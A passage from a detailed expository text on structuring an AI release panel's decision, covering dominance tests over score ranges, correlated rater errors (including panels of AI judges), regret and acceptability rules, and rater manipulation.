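Greco and colleagues' method would need more examples to get this far because it doesn't assume that equal steps on a criterion are equally valuable. It allows for a rater who thinks that raising user benefit from 80 to 90 matters far more than raising it from 60 to 80, so its conclusions are safer. Without any examples, A is necessarily preferred to B only if A does at least as well as B on every criterion. Further examples can add necessary preferences and remove possible ones.

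Corrente and colleagues extend the method to options with score ranges by creating imaginary copies of each option, including one with all its worst scores and one with all its best. If A's worst copy is at least as good as B's best copy under every valuation that fits, A will remain at least as good as B whichever scores within those ranges the raters later agree on. This matches the first step of the dominance test, which uses A's lowest scores and B's highest.

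Panels can chain necessary preferences, but they shouldn't chain possible ones. Under the original weight limits, general release could beat hold by up to 11.25 points, and hold could beat staged release by up to 18.5, yet general release always loses to staged release by at least 2.25. The first two results depend on different scores and weights, which can't all be right at once.

If the panel uses real past releases as examples, raters may judge them by what happened afterwards instead of by what the developer knew at the time. Imaginary cases avoid this, though raters may take them less seriously. Greco and colleagues also suggest grouping the comparisons by how confident the person making them is, so that the analyst can see which conclusions still follow without the doubtful comparisons.

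### When statements contradict each other

Sometimes no weights fit everything a rater has said. The analyst has to check for this before testing for dominance. If there are no allowed weights, there are none under which A loses to B or B loses to A, so a program that skips this check could report that each option dominates the other.

Greco and colleagues give several possible reasons for a contradiction. The person may have made a mistake, such as preferring an option that is worse on every criterion. Their preferences may have changed during the questioning, or they may be thinking of a criterion that isn't on the scorecard. Or their preferences may not fit a weighted sum, for instance because the value of a better monitor depends on how often the model refuses. In the last two cases the scorecard has to change, so the analyst should ask about them before deleting any statements.

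If the scorecard is sound, the analyst can look for the smallest group of statements whose removal leaves some weights that fit the rest. Greco and colleagues do this with a program that gives each statement a switch that cancels it, then finds a solution with as few switches on as possible. The analyst then rules out that solution and runs the program again to find others, so the person can choose among them.

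Take the rater from the discussion of weight sets, whose three statements together need a total weight of at least 1.10. Withdrawing any one of them solves the problem, but the choice affects the comparison between staged and general release:

| Statement withdrawn | Smallest lead of staged over general release |
|---|---|
| Misuse safety counts at least twice as much as user benefit | −15 |
| User benefit has a weight of at least 0.30 | 5 |
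| Misalignment safety has a weight of at least 0.20 | 9.5 |

Staged release dominates general release after two of the three repairs, the ones that keep the first statement. The rater therefore has to decide whether to keep that statement, but if they do, it doesn't matter for this comparison which of the others they give up. Running the test under each repair can spare a rater from revising answers that make no difference. It also guards against the risk, noted by Salo and Hämäläinen, that an automatic procedure may delete the statement the person feels surest about.

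Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the statements and allow them to be slightly wrong. Greco and colleagues limit the total error and accept that the results will then contradict at least one of the person's comparisons. For the three statements about weights, the smallest sufficient change is to let user benefit have a weight of about 0.267 instead of 0.30. The only weights that fit are then about 0.533, 0.20 and 0.267, and staged release leads general release by at least 9 points. But this makes a rater who contradicted themselves look as if they had given exact weights. An analyst who uses this method should allow more error than the minimum and check whether the result holds.

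Showing raters which answers are still consistent can prevent contradictions. Suppose a rater has said that misuse safety counts one to two times as much as user benefit, and that misalignment safety counts half as much as misuse safety. Misalignment safety must then count half to one times as much as user benefit. Salo and Hämäläinen call such limits consistency bounds. A rater who wants to answer outside them can change an earlier answer while they still remember why they gave it.

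Asking for broader statements also reduces the risk of contradiction, but Salo and Hämäläinen note that such statements are less likely to produce a dominance result. Even so, a single broad statement was enough to rule out general release.

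## Checking for errors that raters share

A dominance result covers every combination of scores inside the ranges, but an option's true score, the one raters would give if they knew all the facts, may lie outside its range. In the running example, staged release depends on the developer's ability to vet organizations. If every rater overlooks the same way around the vetting, they will all score staged release too high. The whole range will then be too high, but it may still be narrow enough to seem reliable.

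*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns that organizations often treat agreement among evaluators as corroboration, although agreement is weaker evidence when the evaluators share training data, evidence or rubrics. The same applies to human evaluators. The 16 employees who judged Claude Opus 4.6 worked for the same employer and answered the same leading question. Discussion can also move a panel's score outside the range of its members' individual scores, as happened with one score in Pape's recruitment panel.

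### How often a range misses the truth

Suppose k raters score an option, each is as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors are independent. The range from the lowest score to the highest misses the truth only if every rater errs on the same side. The chance that all k are too high is (1/2)ᵏ, and the chance that all are too low is the same, so the range misses with probability

2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2¹⁻ᵏ

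Now suppose the errors follow a bell curve and any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Each rater's error is then the sum of a shared part, S, and a part of the rater's own, U. A correlation of 0.5 means that S and U vary equally. The range misses the truth if S + U is positive for every rater or negative for every rater. In other words, −S must be smaller than all the U's or larger than all of them. Because a bell curve is symmetric, −S and the k U's are k + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, and equally likely to be the largest, so the range misses with probability

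2/(k + 1)

| Raters | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 39 | almost 0% | 5% |

The range from six independent raters would miss the true value less often than the range from 39 raters with a correlation of 0.5. Reviewers can't detect this from the correlated raters' range. Its width depends only on the U's, so it is on average about 29% narrower than the range from the same number of equally accurate independent raters.

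Only half of these misses threaten a particular dominance result, since the other half are in the winning option's favor.

Real panels can do worse than these figures. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) studied panels run by Delft University of Technology, whose experts had answered check questions with known answers. In one panel of eight experts on how material spreads after a nuclear accident, all eight best estimates fell on the same side of the truth on 10 of the 23 check questions. The 2/(k + 1) formula predicts about five. If the experts had been independent, there would probably have been none or one, even allowing for each expert's own tendency to guess low.

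Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of their panels, which they thought might be less dependence than many people would expect. However, most panels had few check questions, and they noticed that dependence tended to appear in panels with many. Of the ten panels they tested with more than 20 questions, nine failed the test of independence. Some of the panels with fewer questions may have had too little data to reveal a shared error.

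### The effective number of raters

Correlation also limits how accurate a panel's average can be. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If each rater's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two raters is r, the average of k raters has an error variance of

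σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The average of n independent raters has an error variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

This n is the effective number of raters. With a correlation r of 0.5, five raters are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 1.8. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here, however many raters are added.

An analyst shouldn't put the effective number of raters into the formula for independent ranges, because the result would overstate how often the range misses the truth. The average of nine raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is less accurate than the average of two independent raters, but the nine raters' range misses the truth only 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the two independent raters. A range keeps the unusual scores that an average smooths away, which is one reason to prefer ranges when raters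 share errors.

The benefit of extra opinions can run out quickly, as it does with economists' forecasts. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, analyzed 15,455 forecasting contests with an average of 35 economists each. A randomly chosen economist was off by about 22%, and pooling everyone's forecasts reduced the error only to about 20%. The economists didn't know one another's forecasts, so they were under no pressure to conform, but their errors still failed to cancel out. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026) found that averaging five to ten forecasters captures most of the available gain.

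### Nine AI judges worth about two

A developer that wants more opinions could ask AI models, which can score thousands of cases cheaply. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much a panel of such judges adds. Nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

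On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

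All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those answers were right, compared with 63.1% on the remaining pairs. But the 9.1% error rate on the unanimous pairs was far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculated for independent judges.

Kohli then tried to improve the panel's accuracy. One standard method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, and another gives more accurate judges more weight. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the weights came from the correct answers. A method that adjusts for correlation directly closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

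Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 independent votes.

Panels of human annotators appeared to do better, and Kohli estimated that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same datasets. This comparison favors the humans, because their own majority defined the right answer. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, Kohli's method counted the misreading as correct and any judge who read it properly as wrong. Kohli also built each human panel by drawing ten labels per pair from the pooled answers, instead of following ten particular people, so the result can't show whether colleagues with the same training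 make the same mistakes.

A larger panel in July gave a similar number but a more encouraging result. In *SynthAVE* (2026), Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon used 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) to check product details, such as whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, it outperformed every individual judge. An expert who audited 100 of its unanimous answers found nothing to correct, and neither did a second expert. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The audit also covered only answers that matched the existing label in the product data, so unanimity wasn't the only evidence that they were correct.

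The models in these studies are no longer the strongest, but newer ones may not share fewer errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) cites two studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

### What discussion does to the spread

Fortuna and Bertalanič's own experiment is closer to scoring, because the models gave numbers instead of labels. They gave 529 estimation problems to 15 small open-weight models, each in teams of up to 30 copies. Typically, about 91% of the variation in a model's errors came from mistakes it repeated whenever it answered the same question. A team of 30 therefore reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single copy. Removing the bias on each question would have allowed a reduction of 74–79%.

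Different models shared errors too. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 models would provide only as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then let teams of five copies see one another's answers and revise their own twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the error the copies shared changed by less than 1%. A release panel that recorded its range after such a debate would therefore record a much narrower one that was hardly closer to the truth. When the copies revised without seeing anyone else's answers, they gained at least as much accuracy and their answers spread further apart. The models were small and ran without extended reasoning, so stronger raters might gain more from discussion, but the experiment still supports keeping the raters' first scores.

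Even accurate raters should disagree sometimes if they judge independently. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated what happens when 20 independent advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. Unanimity alone doesn't show whether the raters are all right or all wrong. If raters agree on hard questions much more often than their individual accuracy would predict, the analyst should suspect that they share errors.

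### From labeling tasks to safety scores

These studies measured something simpler than a safety score. In the product task, the answer was usually in the description, so another reader could check it. A misuse safety score for staged release is partly a forecast of what attackers will try, and the developer may never find out whether it was right. The raters can also all be missing the same evidence, a source of shared error that hardly arises when a judge compares two sentences.

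*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognizing explicit harm such as violence. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which covers the psychological safety of chatbots, found that disagreement among judges was systematic, not random. If one judge is an outlier on the most safety-critical cases, averaging the judges' ratings is therefore the wrong response, because that judge's errors don't cancel out.

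Forecasts about biological misuse are closer to the judgments in a release review, and they show people sharing errors. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results of a randomized trial of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with access to AI would complete three core tasks, but only 5% did. The superforecasters' median was 16%, the virologists' was 40% and the biosecurity experts' was in between. A range built from these three medians would have been well above the actual 5%.

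In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the error was in the opposite direction. Most of the 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A panel that relied on such experts could have scored misuse safety too low in the first case and too high in the second.

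None of these studies had raters score release options, so they don't establish the correlation for a release panel. A panel could try to measure its own with check questions, as the Delft studies did. But Kohli's estimate stabilized only after about 200 items, and a release panel is unlikely to have that many questions with known answers. The panel would do better to work out how large a shared error would have to be to change its conclusion.

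### Leniency and blind spots

Some shared errors do no harm to a comparison. Suppose three raters score misuse safety as follows:

| | General release | Staged release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Moderate rater | 20 | 65 | 45 |
| Lenient rater | 30 | 75 | 45 |

Their scores produce the running example's ranges of 10–30 and 55–75. The dominance test pairs the strict rater's score for staged release with the lenient rater's score for general release, which gives a gap of 25, although every rater sees a gap of 45. Using the raters' own gap raises the smallest lead of staged release from 2.25 to 8.25, as in the earlier example where the two scores moved together. If all three raters are ten points too lenient toward both options, the gap stays the same.

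Real raters will rarely agree so neatly. The analyst can subtract one option's score from the other's for each rater, then use the smallest gap. This gap is never smaller than the one between the ends of the ranges, so using it can strengthen the result but not weaken it. To calculate it, the panel must keep each rater's scores together instead of recording only the lowest and highest.

The stronger result holds only if the gap between the final scores stays within the limits the raters gave. The panel might later settle on 55 for staged release and 30 for general release, for instance if the strict rater convinced the others that vetting is weak and the lenient rater convinced them that the model's refusals are strong. Both scores are inside the original ranges, but the 25-point gap between them is smaller than the raters' limits allow. The lead of 8.25 would then no longer hold, though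 the original lead of 2.25 still would.

Leniency toward every option also matters when the panel applies a floor. If every rater is six points too lenient, the lowest score for staged release should be 49 instead of 55, so that option no longer clearly passes a floor of 50.

An error that raters share is more likely to distort a comparison when it affects only one option. If attackers can pose as legitimate organizations, staged release should score lower on misuse safety, but general release shouldn't, since anyone can sign up for it anyway. In the dominance test, a drop of 7.5 points was enough to erase staged release's lead.

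A mistake about the model itself would affect the scores of all three options, but not equally. If the raters underestimate how much the model could help an attacker, correcting the mistake would probably lower the score for general release the most and the score for hold the least. This would strengthen the case for staged release over general release but weaken the case for staged release over hold. The analyst therefore has to work out how each possible mistake would change the gaps between the options' scores, and can't rely on a single figure for how strongly the raters' errors correlate.

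Fortuna and Bertalanič's results suggest that blind spots may be a larger problem than leniency among AI raters. They used questions with known answers to correct each model's estimates. This removed the overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but left the errors specific to each question almost unchanged, and those were by far the larger part of the error. Leniency may account for more of the error in a release review, because release options for one model have more in common than unrelated estimation problems do.

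### The smallest error that reopens the choice

The analyst can report how wrong the raters would all have to be about staged release before general release could win under some allowed combination:

| Shared mistake about staged release | Using the ranges | Using the 45-point gap on misuse safety |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safety too high | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| Misalignment safety too high | 6.4 | 23.6 |
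| User benefit too high | 6.4 | 23.6 |
| All three too high | 2.25 | 8.25 |

An error larger than the figure in the table puts general release back on the list of options, but doesn't necessarily make it the top choice. With midpoint scores and weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, staged release leads by 21 points, so the raters would have to overrate staged release's misuse safety by more than 52.5 points before general release came out ahead.

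Raters can judge whether a shared error of 7.5 points is plausible only if they know what would cause one. The panel can ask how a skilled group could get dangerous help faster than the several weeks that a score of 50 represents, and whether anyone has tested for this. For example, if an attacker could pass the vetting in a week with a false company registration, and nobody has tested this, the panel shouldn't rely on a margin of 7.5 points.

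### Widening the ranges

The panel can also widen its ranges to allow for shared errors. Where raters have scored both options, it should widen the range for the difference between the scores rather than the range for each score, because leniency that raises both scores equally cancels out in the difference.

Suppose the three raters' gaps on misuse safety had been 35, 45 and 55. Their average is 45, and their standard deviation, s, is 10. This spread reveals only the part of the errors that the raters don't share. If their errors about the gap have a correlation of r, the shared part has a standard deviation of s√(r/(1 − r)), and averaging k raters leaves some of their separate errors as well. If the errors follow a bell curve, a low estimate of the true gap is therefore

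average gap − 2s√(r/(1 − r) + 1/k)

The factor of 2 gives an interval that would contain the true gap about 95% of the time if r and the spread were known exactly. With the other two criteria unchanged, the results are:

| Correlation | Low estimate of the gap | Smallest lead of staged over general release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 21.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.61 | 17.5 | 0 |

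Staged release still dominates at the correlation Kohli found among AI judges, but not if the correlation is above 0.61. Widening the gaps on the other criteria would reduce the lead further. Three raters also allow only a rough estimate of the spread, so a cautious analyst would subtract more.

The formula fails when the raters agree exactly. If they all estimate a gap of 45, s is zero and the formula doesn't widen anything, even though they may all be making the same mistake. The panel then needs another guide, such as the errors in its members' estimates on earlier questions. If those estimates were off by as much as 20 points, the panel could use a gap of 25 instead of 45.

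A developer might object that this widening is arbitrary. Nobody knows the right correlation for the panel, and a rater who dislikes the result could keep demanding wider ranges until the result no longer holds. The panel can limit this by choosing its method before anyone runs the dominance test and applying it to every option. A rater who later wants more widening should have to describe a mistake that the other raters could all have made.

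Leaving the ranges unadjusted assumes that the raters share no errors, which the studies of economists, AI judges and nuclear safety experts all make hard to defend. The panel can report that the result holds for correlations up to 0.61, without settling on one value, and let the decision maker consider whether these raters' errors are likely to be more correlated than that.

### Raters with different evidence

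If a plausible shared error would overturn the result, adding more raters of the same kind will help little. At the correlation Kohli measured, even an unlimited number of AI judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Reducing the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make the existing nine judges equivalent to about 3.5.

Choosing raters from different organizations or model families may not reduce shared error enough, as Kohli's pairs of judges showed. It is better to choose people who have learned about the options in different ways. For staged release, the panel could ask one person to apply for access under a false identity, another to study how customers misused earlier restricted models, and a third to attack the safeguards directly. They should score the option before they see the developer's summary or one another's findings.

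Such raters may well widen the range, and staged release may then no longer dominate. If the false application succeeds, for example, the panel will have found the blind spot in time to change the vetting.

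## Choosing when more than one option remains

Even with well-checked ranges, staged release and hold may both stay on the list. The panel then has to decide which disagreements to discuss next, when to stop, and how to choose if neither option ever dominates.

### What further agreement could settle

Staged release's lead over hold still ranges from −18.5 to 28.25 points. The panel can't choose between them by agreeing on weights alone, because each option could lose even under the weights that favor it most. Under those weights, staged release could lose by 5 points and hold by 15.5.

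Agreeing on scores brings the panel closer to an answer. With every score at its midpoint, staged release loses by at most 1.5 points, which happens under the security team's weights. Staged release would then dominate with one more small agreement, either on a misuse safety score of 68 for it instead of 65, or on a weight for user benefit of at least 0.23 instead of 0.20.

### What to discuss first

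Pape proposed a measure called the Value of Agreement for choosing which option a panel should discuss next. It favors options whose agreed scores would eliminate others that nobody has discussed yet.

The analyst first predicts the scores the group will settle on, for instance by taking the median of the raters' individual scores, and calculates each option's total from them. The highest predicted total, φ, is a guess at the winner's final total. For each option i, the analyst then supposes that the panel has agreed on the predicted scores for i, and counts the options whose range of possible totals still has φ inside it. The first measure is

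g_A(i) = number of options − number of ranges that still contain φ

The panel discusses the option with the highest g_A. If several options tie, it picks the one with the highest value of

g_B(i) = highest possible total of i − φ

An option that could end up far above φ is unlikely to drop out without a discussion, so the panel may as well have that discussion now.

Pape illustrates this with four options, three raters and two equally weighted criteria:

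| | Range of totals | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 28–97 | 66 |
| Option 2 | 0–76 | 23 |
| Option 3 | 8–57 | 45 |
| Option 4 | 37–74 | 58 |

Here φ is 66, and the ranges of options 1, 2 and 4 contain it. All three raters scored option 4 above option 2 on the second criterion. If the panel settles on the predicted score of 38 for option 4 on that criterion, option 2 can score at most 38 on it, and its highest possible total falls from 76 to 64. Only option 1's range would then contain φ, so g_A for option 4 is 3. (Pape's worked example gives 1, which is the number of ranges that would still contain φ.) The other options have a g_A of 2 or less, so the panel should discuss option 4 first.

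In the running example, with weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 and midpoints as predictions, staged release and hold tie on the first measure. The highest possible total is 7.75 points above φ for staged release and 2.25 points above it for hold, so staged release goes first.

Besides the median, an analyst can predict an agreement with the social judgment scheme, a model from psychology that gives raters more influence the closer their scores are to other people's. For scores of 55, 62, 70 and 75, the median is 66, but the scheme predicts about 71 because 70 and 75 are closest together. Pape warns against using the scheme when someone with an extreme view can show that the view is correct, or when the group recognizes that person as the expert. In a safety review, that person may be the one who found a flaw in the safeguards. The analyst should also keep the predictions hidden from the group.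 At a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, participants who had seen the medians adopted them for 31 of 35 options.

Pape tested the method on 360 artificial problems with eight raters, five criteria and 25 to 100 options. In 240 of them, only the scores were uncertain. Using the Value of Agreement to choose which option to discuss took about 50% fewer discussions than always choosing the option with the widest range, and about 45% fewer than choosing at random. For example, with 100 options, wide ranges and unpredictable agreements, it took 3.3 discussions on average, compared with 7.7 for the widest range and 6.3 for random choice. Choosing the widest range did worse than random choice because it skipped options with high, narrow ranges, which often win.

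In the other 120 problems, only the weights were uncertain, and the savings were just 8% and 19%. With five criteria, discussing the widest weight range first already took only 29% more discussions than the theoretical minimum.

The method can save few discussions in a release review with three options. It would help more if a developer were comparing dozens of combinations of access rules and safeguards. Unlike the running example, none of Pape's problems left both scores and weights open, and the simulated groups always settled on values inside their ranges.

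### Four rules and two answers

If time runs out, the panel needs a decision rule. Several rules use regret, which is how far an option's total falls short of the best option's total under the same scores and weights. The table compares four common rules, using every allowed score and weight:

| Rule | Staged release | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case total | 59.5 | 48.5 | Staged release |
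| Highest best-case total | 76.75 | 78 | Hold |
| Highest midpoint of the range of totals | 68.1 | 63.3 | Staged release |
| Smallest maximum regret | 18.5 | 28.25 | Staged release |

Salo and Hämäläinen suggest that cautious rules, such as choosing the option with the highest worst-case score, may suit decisions with high stakes and major uncertainty. Here that rule favors releasing the model in stages, because the low user benefit of holding the model back also counts as a bad outcome. A panel that wants to be cautious only about safety should set a minimum safety score instead. Holding the model back scores highest only under the most optimistic rule, by 1.25 points.

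Salo and Hämäläinen also mention a rule for groups, which picks the option that minimizes the largest relative loss to any member. A member's relative loss is how far the chosen option scores below their favorite, divided by the gap between their favorite and least favorite. With midpoint scores, the security team loses 1.5 points out of a gap of 28, or 5%, under staged release. The product team loses 11.6 points out of 17, or 68%, under hold. This rule therefore also picks staged release.

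### Counting the combinations that each option wins

Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA) draws many combinations of scores and weights at random and ranks the options under each. According to *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026), one of its central measures is the rank acceptability index, the probability that an option takes a given rank. Another measure, the pairwise winning index, is the probability that one option beats another. In *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices*, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021) count a tie as half a win.

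With midpoint scores and all allowed weights equally likely, staged release comes first in about 95% of cases and hold in 5%. If the scores also vary independently, with every value in each range equally likely, staged release comes first in roughly 85% of cases.

The 95% is the share of the weight set in which staged release wins, and a panel shouldn't read it as the chance that staged release is the right decision. The raters may not be spread evenly over that set. The security team's weights lie in the 5% where hold wins, and the index would still be 95% if half the panel shared those weights.

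SMAA can also show what priorities would lead someone to prefer hold. The weights under which hold wins average about 0.467 for misuse safety, 0.326 for misalignment safety and 0.207 for user benefit. The panel can ask whether anyone would defend weights like these.

An option that rarely comes first may still be a good compromise. In the workshop example from *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information*, the scores and criterion weights were exact and only the five students' influence varied. Lisbon came first in 92% of simulations and Porto in 0.12%. But Porto's score was within a tenth of the scale of the best city's in 94% of simulations, and Porto became the most promising choice once Lisbon was ruled out. A panel that uses SMAA should therefore also count how often each option comes close to winning.

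### When a third option changes the order

Regret and SMAA share a weakness, which Salo and Hämäläinen demonstrate with small examples. In the first, two options have exact scores on two criteria and the weights have no limits. Then a third option, C, joins the list:

| | Scores | Share of weights won, without C | Share of weights won, with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 0 | 54% | 31% |
| B | 0, 60 | 46% | 38% |
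| C | 60, 22.5 | – | 31% |

SMAA recommends A at first but B once C is available, even though A and B haven't changed. C resembles A, so it takes more of A's share than of B's.

The same thing happens with regret in the second example:

| | Scores | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 60, 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 80, 10 | – | 50 |

Someone who chose A could now miss out on C's 80 points on the first criterion, so the rule switches to B.

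A rater could exploit this by proposing an option they don't want. In the running example, the limits on the weights prevent such a proposal from putting hold ahead of staged release under the regret rule. Even a new option that scored 100 on both kinds of safety and 0 on user benefit would raise staged release's maximum regret only to 20.5, still below hold's 28.25.

The result of the rule based on relative losses depends more on which options are listed. If the panel deletes general release because staged release dominates it, each team's least favorite option becomes the other team's favorite. One team then loses 100% of its gap whichever option the panel picks, so the two options tie under the rule.

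Rules that judge each option only by its own range, such as choosing the option with the highest worst case, can't produce these reversals. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest that people who find reversals unacceptable should choose with one of those rules and use maximum regret only to judge whether further discussion is worthwhile.

### When to stop talking

A panel can use a looser test than strict dominance. Pape describes one, quasi-dominance, which accepts an option if no other could beat it by more than a set tolerance. If the scores in the running example settle at their midpoints, a tolerance of 2 points lets the panel choose staged release without agreeing on weights. With the original ranges, the tolerance would have to be 18.5 points.

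Before accepting a tolerance, the panel should work out what it means in concrete terms. Under the weights that are worst for staged release, misuse safety has a weight of 0.50, so a tolerance of 2 points equals 4 points of misuse safety. A tolerance of 18.5 would equal 37, which is most of the distance between letting anyone get dangerous help and making a skilled group work several weeks for it. A tolerance for small losses also shouldn't excuse an option that falls below a floor.

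Computer scientists use a similar idea to decide when software should stop questioning a user. In *RIGA* (2023), the software asks about preferences until the smallest maximum regret of any option drops below a tolerance. *UCP-Networks* (2013) also has the software stop when no remaining question would improve the result enough to be worth asking. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) picks the question with the greatest potential to reduce regret. In the running example, the score with the greatest potential to do so is the misuse safety of staged release. If the panel settles on 75 for that score, the maximum regret falls from 18.5 to 9. At 65 it falls to 13.5, and at 55 it doesn't change.

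With this approach, a panel knows how much it could lose by stopping now, but not how long it would have to continue. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that an established regret method sets no advance limit on how many questions are needed to reach a given bound. A release panel therefore needs a deadline as well as a tolerance.

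Salo and Hämäläinen's general principle is that more questioning should reduce the expected loss by at least as much as the burden it imposes. In their model, if precise answers are burdensome enough to obtain, it is best to stop while some numbers are still uncertain. For a release review, the largest burden is often the delay, and the people who bear it may not be on the panel.

### Defaults and the cost of delay

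A deadline only works if everyone knows what happens when it passes. Some existing rules amount to "hold unless settled". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework for models at critical capability levels, the thresholds Google DeepMind uses. Under that framework, such a model can be deployed externally only after a governance body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that some regulation, including from the European Commission, requires companies to give their reasons for deploying a model. Both arrangements put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model.

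Under "hold unless settled", delay hurts would-be users, including defenders who could use the model to fix software. The developer loses revenue, and raters who oppose release can win by prolonging the discussion. Under "release unless settled", possible victims of misuse are the ones at risk, and raters who favor release gain from a stalemate. A mistaken hold is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because the panel can release a model later but can't undo an attack that the model made possible. That is a good reason to hold by default, though not to hold forever.

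*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight AI systems, which anyone can download. Withholding such a system can give defenders a head start, but this benefit vanishes as attackers find substitutes more quickly. If the head start is the only benefit and any delay has a downside, the best length of delay also shrinks to zero. In the running example, a delay could also give the developer time to test its vetting.

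The same paper recommends recording who is affected, how likely each group is to gain access with and without the restriction, and which events would reopen the decision. These events include the release of new foreign models that anyone can download, a large drop in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed guardrails, and failure to deliver promised protections.

A panel could combine these ideas by making the default temporary. For example, the panel could hold the model for six weeks while it tests the vetting, then choose the option with the smallest maximum regret among those that pass every floor. Nobody could then keep the model on hold by refusing to agree.

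### Raters who score to win

A rater who wants hold to win can exploit the ranges by exaggerating a single score. Suppose the rater who honestly thinks staged release deserves 55 for misuse safety writes down 32. Staged release's worst-case total falls to 48, the midpoint of its range falls to 62.4 and its maximum regret rises to 30. All three rules that favored staged release now favor hold. Staged release also stops dominating general release, so the panel has to reopen its comparison of the two.

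Averaging the scores limits the damage but, as with weights, still rewards exaggeration. Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that using the median removes this incentive for a rater who wants the group's score to be as close as possible to their own. If the four scores are 55, 62, 70 and 75, changing the 55 to 32 lowers the average from 65.5 to 59.75 but leaves the median at 66.

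But a rater may care more about which option wins than about an accurate score. Dietrich and List's result also covers a rule that always takes the lowest score, yet the rater in the example lowered that score from 55 to 32 to help the "hold" option. A rater can move the median this way too, though the other raters' scores limit the effect. If the rater who believes the score should be 75 submits 0, the median falls from 66 to 58.5.

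Taking the median of each weight also causes problems. Suppose three raters want (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The medians are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, which sum to 0.95 rather than 1. The analyst can rescale them, but each final weight then depends on what the raters said about the other criteria, which gives raters new ways to manipulate it. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities constrain one another in this way, no method can rule out manipulation if it accepts all consistent judgments, always gives a consistent result, treats raters equally and favors neither side when a panel splits between two views.

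Another safeguard is to drop the highest and lowest scores. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) examines 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, which began doing this in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges gave athletes from their own country 0.365 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the other judges gave the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, but neither this remaining difference nor the 66% drop was statistically significant. The bias fell sharply in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but hardly at all in women's finals. The organizers also enlarged the panels, which could explain a fall of up to 20%, and later added an automatic alert for outlying scores. The study is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that trimming makes judges more honest.

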